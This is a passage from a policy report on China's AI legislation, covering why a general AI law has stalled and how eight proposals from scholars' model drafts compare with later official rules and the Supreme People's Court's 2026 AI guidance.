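Wang Hongyu of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission gave the fullest official account in a July 2024 speech, which Geopolitechs summarized. The AI law was then still on the State Council's preparatory list. Wang argued that pursuing safety too hard could hold back the technology and make China lose its place in the competition between major powers. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 as an example of how a law could affect a young car industry. He said officials should first extend existing law through interpretation, let local governments or the State Council make rules for particular uses,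 and deal with urgent problems through small laws or amendments.

Geopolitechs concluded from this speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least two to three years. Sheehan had also expected a wait of at least two years, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI had written in 2023 of a "likely lengthy and complicated process". These forecasts have been much more accurate than the newspapers' predictions, and none of the three forecasters treated the scholars' drafts as a sign that a law was near.

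Wang's speech is good evidence that economic worries mattered inside the legislature. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) gave much the same explanation the following March, citing rivalry with the United States and industry calls for growth.

Chinese scholars more often say that it is too early for an AI law. Several experts interviewed for Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) raised the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to regulate early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but very hard to regulate by the time they are clear. The newspaper described an initial consensus among scholars that China could not expect to write one comprehensive law in a single step. Caixin reported on the Zhejiang draft one day after the article appeared online, so evidently not all scholars agreed.

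Zhi Zhenfeng gives more detailed reasons for waiting. He is a research fellow at the CASS Institute of Law, where Zhou Hui, the leader of the model law team, also works. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), a July interview, he favored making rules field by field and passing a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argued that AI's uses are so varied that a general law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and legislative experiments could provide experience for a national statute.

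He said that before writing one, lawmakers should understand how AI develops, know how industries use it, and have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them. None of these conditions has a threshold that an outsider could check, so officials could declare them met next year or in ten years. His priorities for the next three to five years include clearer rules on training data and liability, and moving requirements such as algorithm filing from departmental rules into higher-level law.

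Two scholars at one institute therefore gave quite different impressions of how soon a law should come, and an analyst who treated the model law as the CASS position would have missed the difference. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University said that AI legislation should focus on a general framework that sets out which values the industry must respect, and who decides what and by which procedures.

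According to Zhi, China's path has always been to make narrow rules first and a general law later. The plans suggest a less orderly history, because the State Council listed an AI law two years running and then dropped it. *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, an overview from the legal directory Chambers, calls this a pivot from standalone legislation to the existing legal framework. The 2025 amendment that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law fits that description, and it was a Category I project in the five-year plan.

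Rivalry between ministries could also have slowed the work. The State Council's 2025 plan requires drafters to get other departments' consent for provisions on the division of responsibilities, permits or tax breaks. The later CASS drafts contain all three, so an official bill modeled on them would need the consent of many departments. This is an inference from procedure, and no official or analyst has publicly reported such a dispute over the AI law.

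### Earlier laws

The closest precedent is the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect sixteen years after the scholars' draft that officials had requested. That gap suggests scholars' drafts are a poor guide to when a law will come.

Like AI legislation, the Antarctic law of November 2026 was not listed by title in the 2023 five-year plan and depended on the same catch-all clause. But the NPC's environmental committee disclosed in its 2023 report that it had already completed a draft during the previous term, and promised to submit it. This gave forecasters a much better reason to expect a law than the clause alone did.

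The Patriotic Education Law took even less time. According to a legislative report of December 2022, the Legislative Affairs Commission had begun drafting it with Party bodies to carry out Xi's instructions. The Standing Committee passed it in October 2023. In both cases the legislature had said publicly that its own staff or committees were writing a bill. In May 2026, by contrast, the Standing Committee was still asking others to proceed with the research and drafting for AI legislation.

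## Which proposals later appeared in official rules

A draft can predict what officials will require even if it is a poor guide to when a law will come. China has no AI statute to compare with the scholars' drafts, but its regulators have kept issuing AI rules. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court also issued 24 articles of guidance on how judges should decide AI disputes.

### Eight provisions scored

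Choosing provisions after reading the official rules can make the drafts look more predictive than they are. To limit this, six of the eight provisions below come from the six subjects used earlier to compare the two drafts: permits, the regulator, liability, training data, open source and frontier risk. For each subject, the table lists the proposal that departs further from existing law. The other two provisions, on labels and on notices to AI services, are included because officials have since made rules on both, so they bias the results in the drafts' favor.

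The scores are this report's own and cover the period up to early December 2026. A draft provision gets no credit if a binding Chinese rule already contained it. "Partly adopted" means officials took up the idea but attached conditions that exclude much of what the draft covered.

| Proposal | Draft | Official position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits for AI on a negative list | CASS 1.0, Arts. 23–24 (Aug. 2023) | Registration and ethics review, no list of this kind | Not adopted |
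| National AI Office | CASS 1.0, Art. 12 (Aug. 2023) | Existing agencies issue rules jointly | Not adopted |
| Developers and providers must disprove fault | CASS 1.0, Art. 66 (Aug. 2023) | Claimants must prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise (court opinions, Sept. 2026) | Not adopted |
| Unpaid training on copyrighted works | 2024 draft, Art. 24 (Mar. 2024) | Left open (court opinions, Sept. 2026) | Not adopted |
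| Alignment and safety reports for general AI | 2024 draft, Art. 77 (Mar. 2024) | Non-binding governance framework only (Sept. 2025) | Not adopted |
| Liability relief for open source | 2024 draft, Arts. 90, 95 (Mar. 2024) | Conditional relief at the judge's discretion (court opinions, Sept. 2026) | Partly adopted |
| Notice rule for AI services, including blocked prompts | 2024 draft, Art. 87 (Mar. 2024) | Similar rule for harm to reputation, likeness and privacy (court opinions, Sept. 2026) | Adopted in similar form |
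| Visible and invisible labels | 2024 draft, Art. 48 (Mar. 2024) | Deep synthesis rules (Jan. 2023), then labelling measures (Mar. 2025) | Already official |

A proposal may be missing from official rules because the body that issued them had no power to adopt it, not because officials considered and rejected it. The Supreme People's Court (2026) explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* that it had worked from existing laws because China had no dedicated AI law. Under the Civil Code, only a statute can make defendants disprove fault, so the court could not have adopted Article 66 of the CASS text even if its judges had liked it. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the court's opinions apply ordinary fault liability unless a statute provides for something stricter.

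A reader could easily give Zhang and Yang's draft too much credit for China's labeling rules. Article 48 of the draft repeats much of the wording of the deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023. Those rules already required labels that do not interfere with use, required conspicuous labels where the public might be misled, and banned people from removing labels. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies required visible and invisible labels on AI-generated content, using the same two Chinese terms as Article 48. Those terms did not originate in the draft, since a national standards committee had used them for watermarks in August 2023.

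The ban on unfair pricing also predates both drafts. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun, lists it among the main points of the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Both drafts forbid "unreasonable differential treatment", and the 2026 court opinions make businesses liable when they use algorithms to discriminate unreasonably on price, but this match doesn't show that the drafts anticipated policy.

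The amended Cybersecurity Law is no better evidence. Its AI article, which the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* for January 2026 describes as a foundation for AI governance, provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, and for better ethics norms and risk monitoring. The drafts contain similar provisions, but so does the State Council's 2017 plan for AI development, which Article 15 of the CASS text mentions by name.

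### Permits and a national regulator

No Chinese regulator has published a list of AI products that need a permit before research can begin, but two existing procedures partly serve the same purpose.

Registration is one proposal that appears in official rules. According to Han Kun's survey, since 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to carry out a security assessment. The generative AI rules of July 2023 extended these duties to chatbots and similar public services. In practice, regulators test a model before they accept the registration, and a company whose model fails cannot launch it. Global Times counted 117 registered large models by March 2024. The process works more like a permit and is stricter than the CASS text, which would let providers of unlisted products register up to ten working days after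 launch. However, the duty depends on a service's influence over public opinion and does not cover research. Regulators also issued the July 2023 rules a month before the CASS team published anything.

Ethics review rules do cover research. In April 2023 the science ministry published draft rules for ethics review in all fields of science. The draft would have required a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that could endanger people. The final rules came out that autumn, and in spring 2026 ten agencies, including the industry ministry, issued separate ethics review measures for AI, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* for April and May 2026.

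The CASS draft's negative list cannot count as a successful forecast of the ministry's list of risky projects that need outside approval, though the two sound much alike. The ministry's list was public four months before the CASS draft, and the CASS team treated ethics review and the permit system as separate. Article 40 of the draft only requires developers to carry out ethics reviews under national rules, as the translation in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) shows.

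Ministries prefer registration partly because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let them create permits through departmental rules. A negative list would therefore need a statute or at least a State Council regulation. The CASS team kept its list in the 2025 version, but such a proposal has no route to adoption while the comprehensive law is stalled.

The proposed National AI Office has not appeared in official rules either. The CAC issued the 2026 measures on humanlike AI services with four other agencies, and guidance on AI agents with two others. The state planning agency has also become more active, and in July 2026 it called for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 issue. Authority over AI is spreading across more agencies. This is consistent with the 2024 draft, which leaves supervision to existing departments, but China already regulated AI that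 way when the draft was written.

### Relief for open-source developers

The 2024 draft exempts free and open-source AI from the law (Article 95). Providers of open-source foundation models would not share liability for their customers' violations, even those they knew about (Article 90).

The court's rule is much narrower. The lawyer You Yunting (2026) quotes it in full in *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？*. Judges should weigh the type of license, any restrictions on use, the developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed before granting "appropriate" relief. A second sentence covers developers who supply "some code modules" needed to build AI software, free and as open source. If they have publicly explained the modules' functions and safety risks, and someone else uses the modules to infringe a person's rights, a court may find the developers not liable.

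The 2024 draft's exemption differs from the court's in three important ways. It is automatic, while the court's depends on the judge. It does not require disclosure. It also covers entire models, while a "code module" might not include a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up most of what an AI company releases. A court could read the phrase broadly enough to include weights, but the opinions do not settle this.

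You doubts that China's leading open models would qualify. He looked up the licenses of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 and found short disclaimers with nothing about functions or risks. Qwen3.8-27B has a longer license, but its three disclaimers are also traditional. He expects companies to rewrite their licenses soon. He may be too pessimistic, because the court asks developers to explain the risks publicly but does not say they must do so in the license. Many developers describe their models in technical reports, which judges might accept.

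A forecaster who relied on the 2024 draft would have correctly predicted that open-source developers would get relief, but misjudged how much. Version 1.0 of the CASS text would have been less useful because it offers no such relief.

The court's staff explained the rule in a commentary published the same day. The business newspaper Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) reports that they argued for a lighter duty of care for people who give code away, because such people make no profit from licensing it and usually cannot control what others do with it. Shen Weixing, who heads an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, gave much the same explanation in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). He added that the biggest argument during the drafting was over whether the rules would hold back the industry.

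The Hangzhou Internet Court considered profit and control more than a year before the Supreme People's Court used them to decide who deserves relief. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a case in which the Hangzhou court held a platform liable after users generated images of the character Ultraman. The court relied on the facts that the platform had adapted an open-source model for particular uses and had earned money from the results.

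### Training on copyrighted works

Article 24 of the 2024 draft would allow developers to train on copyrighted works without permission. The Supreme People's Court considered the issue and made no rule on it. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions had differed widely on unlicensed training and on copyright in AI output (Beijing Youth Daily, *最高法发布重要《意见》：对这两个问题暂不作规定*, 2026).

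Yicai sets out both sides of the training dispute from the staff commentary. Supporters of an exception compare training to human learning. They say that it does not affect the normal market for a work and usually does not reproduce it, and that asking millions of scattered owners for permission would cost too much. Opponents reply that a model can sometimes reproduce a work from its training data or generate something that competes with it. They also want different treatment for different kinds of training, such as commercial and non-commercial, and argue that the current copyright statute and its supporting regulations do not allow such an exception.

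The 2024 draft partly addresses this, because its exception does not apply if training unreasonably harms the owner. But a judge would still have to decide what harm is unreasonable, which is most of the dispute. If opponents are right about the statute, only the legislature or the State Council could adopt a proposal like Article 24.

The court's one change for developers went against what the scholars wanted. A developer that denies infringing someone's copyright must produce evidence about where its training data came from and how it trained and ran the model. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this was the most groundbreaking part of the copyright rules. The requirement partly resembles the 2024 draft's rule that data sources be marked conspicuously, but it applies only in litigation and has no exception.

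The court was more generous to developers on personal information. They may generally train on information that is lawfully public, within reasonable limits, if the person has not clearly refused and the effect on them is not significant. This resembles Article 24, but the court was applying to AI a standard from the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which already allowed companies to process public information within a reasonable scope.

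According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court will guide lower courts on the issues it left open through reference cases and answers to judges' questions, and will make a rule when conditions are ripe. Article 24 has not been a good forecast after two and a half years, though it could still become one.

### Prediction and influence

The notice rule is the closest match in the table. Article 87 of the 2024 draft lets a victim ask a provider to take measures that include blocking prompts. Under the court's version, as described in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), if a user maliciously prompts a model into producing harmful content and the victim notifies the provider, the provider must stop generating the content and block the relevant instructions, or face liability with the user. The court goes further than Article 87 by also requiring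 providers to act on notices about harmful output that the model invented without any bad intent from the user.

This doesn't show that the court took the rule from the scholars. Both versions adapt the Civil Code's notice rule for internet platforms, under which a platform must act once a victim reports an infringement. Blocking prompts was also not a new idea in March 2024. The month before, the Guangzhou Internet Court had ordered an image service to filter keywords so that ordinary prompts would stop producing pictures of Ultraman. The Supreme People's Court's reasoning also follows fairly directly from how language models work. Zhou Jiahai, who heads its research office, argued that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check every output but can act once it receives a notice, according to Beijing News' *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026).

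Scholars and officials read many of the same things, which could produce matches between drafts and official rules. In its launch text, the court cites Xi's call in April 2025 for faster work on AI laws. It also cites the new five-year plan, which calls for rules on who owns AI-generated material and who is responsible for harm. Foreign law could produce matches too. The EU's AI Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from a duty to assist makers of high-risk systems. The court's "code modules" could come from that Act as easily as from Article 90. Companies also take their complaints to both scholars and officials. At the 2025 session of the legislature, the delegate Zhong Bo argued that strict prior authorization for training data could hinder innovation, according to Just Security.

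According to People's Court Daily, the court set up a drafting group for the opinions in 2025. The group went through the questions judges asked most often, reviewed past cases and followed foreign legislation. The court also consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government agencies. It may well have consulted some of the drafts' authors, but the newspaper names none of them.

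The same article provides better evidence because it records who asked for a change, what changed and in which order. The court's adjudication committee, its top decision-making body, asked the drafting group to cover people who use AI to recreate the dead, and the group added the provision to Article 4. For a scholars' draft, equivalent evidence might be a drafter's statement that the group considered a professor's article, or a consultation record containing a proposal that then appears in the next version. Unusual wording would also help, but only after a search for earlier uses, as the example of the labels shows. Sheehan's case for the delivery-worker rules rests on testimony from advisers, and nobody has published anything comparable for the AI drafts.

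A draft that shows where an argument among experts is heading is useful to forecasters even if no official ever reads it. The CASS team's move toward the 2024 scholars' positions by mid-2025 seems to have been useful in this way. Fifteen months later the court adopted a notice rule and partial relief for open source, and left the question of training data open. None of the three proposals in the table from CASS version 1.0 has been adopted. This is a very small sample, and the court may have been free to act on liability but not on permits. Still, a forecaster in 2025 who bet on the points of convergence would have done better than one who bet on the whole CASS text.

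### A simpler forecast

A forecaster who ignored the drafts in 2023 and predicted that regulators would keep issuing narrow rules, one problem at a time, would have been right. Regulators issued the labelling measures in 2025, and in 2026 they issued the measures on AI ethics and humanlike services and the guidance on agents. In June 2026 the financial regulator issued 32 recommendations on AI in banking and insurance, which the law professor Larry Catá Backer reproduced on his blog.

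This forecast implies that proposals requiring a general law will not appear. Neither forecast gets credit for the labels. Of the other seven provisions, this forecast was right on five, the drafts were right on one, the notice rule, and the two share credit for the one on open source. The simpler forecast did better even though the sample favored the drafts.

The simple rule of predicting "more narrow rules" was also much easier to get right, since it would have been safe in almost any year since 2021. But a company could not have used it to prepare for anything in particular. It also doesn't fit the court opinions well, since they cover everything from face swaps to patents and self-driving cars. Unlike the simple rule, the 2024 draft gave forecasters something specific to use on liability, where the court has been most active.

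Neither forecast showed which problem regulators would address next. MLex's April 2025 report on an updated academic proposal did mention recommendations on AI in finance, fourteen months before the banking guidance. But the rules on humanlike services, in force since July 2026, have no real counterpart in either main draft. Article 35 of the CASS text requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and Article 38 of the 2024 draft forbids products that encourage addiction in minors. Neither draft has an article on adults who become attached to a chatbot. To anticipate that rule, a forecaster needed to watch how people were using the products.
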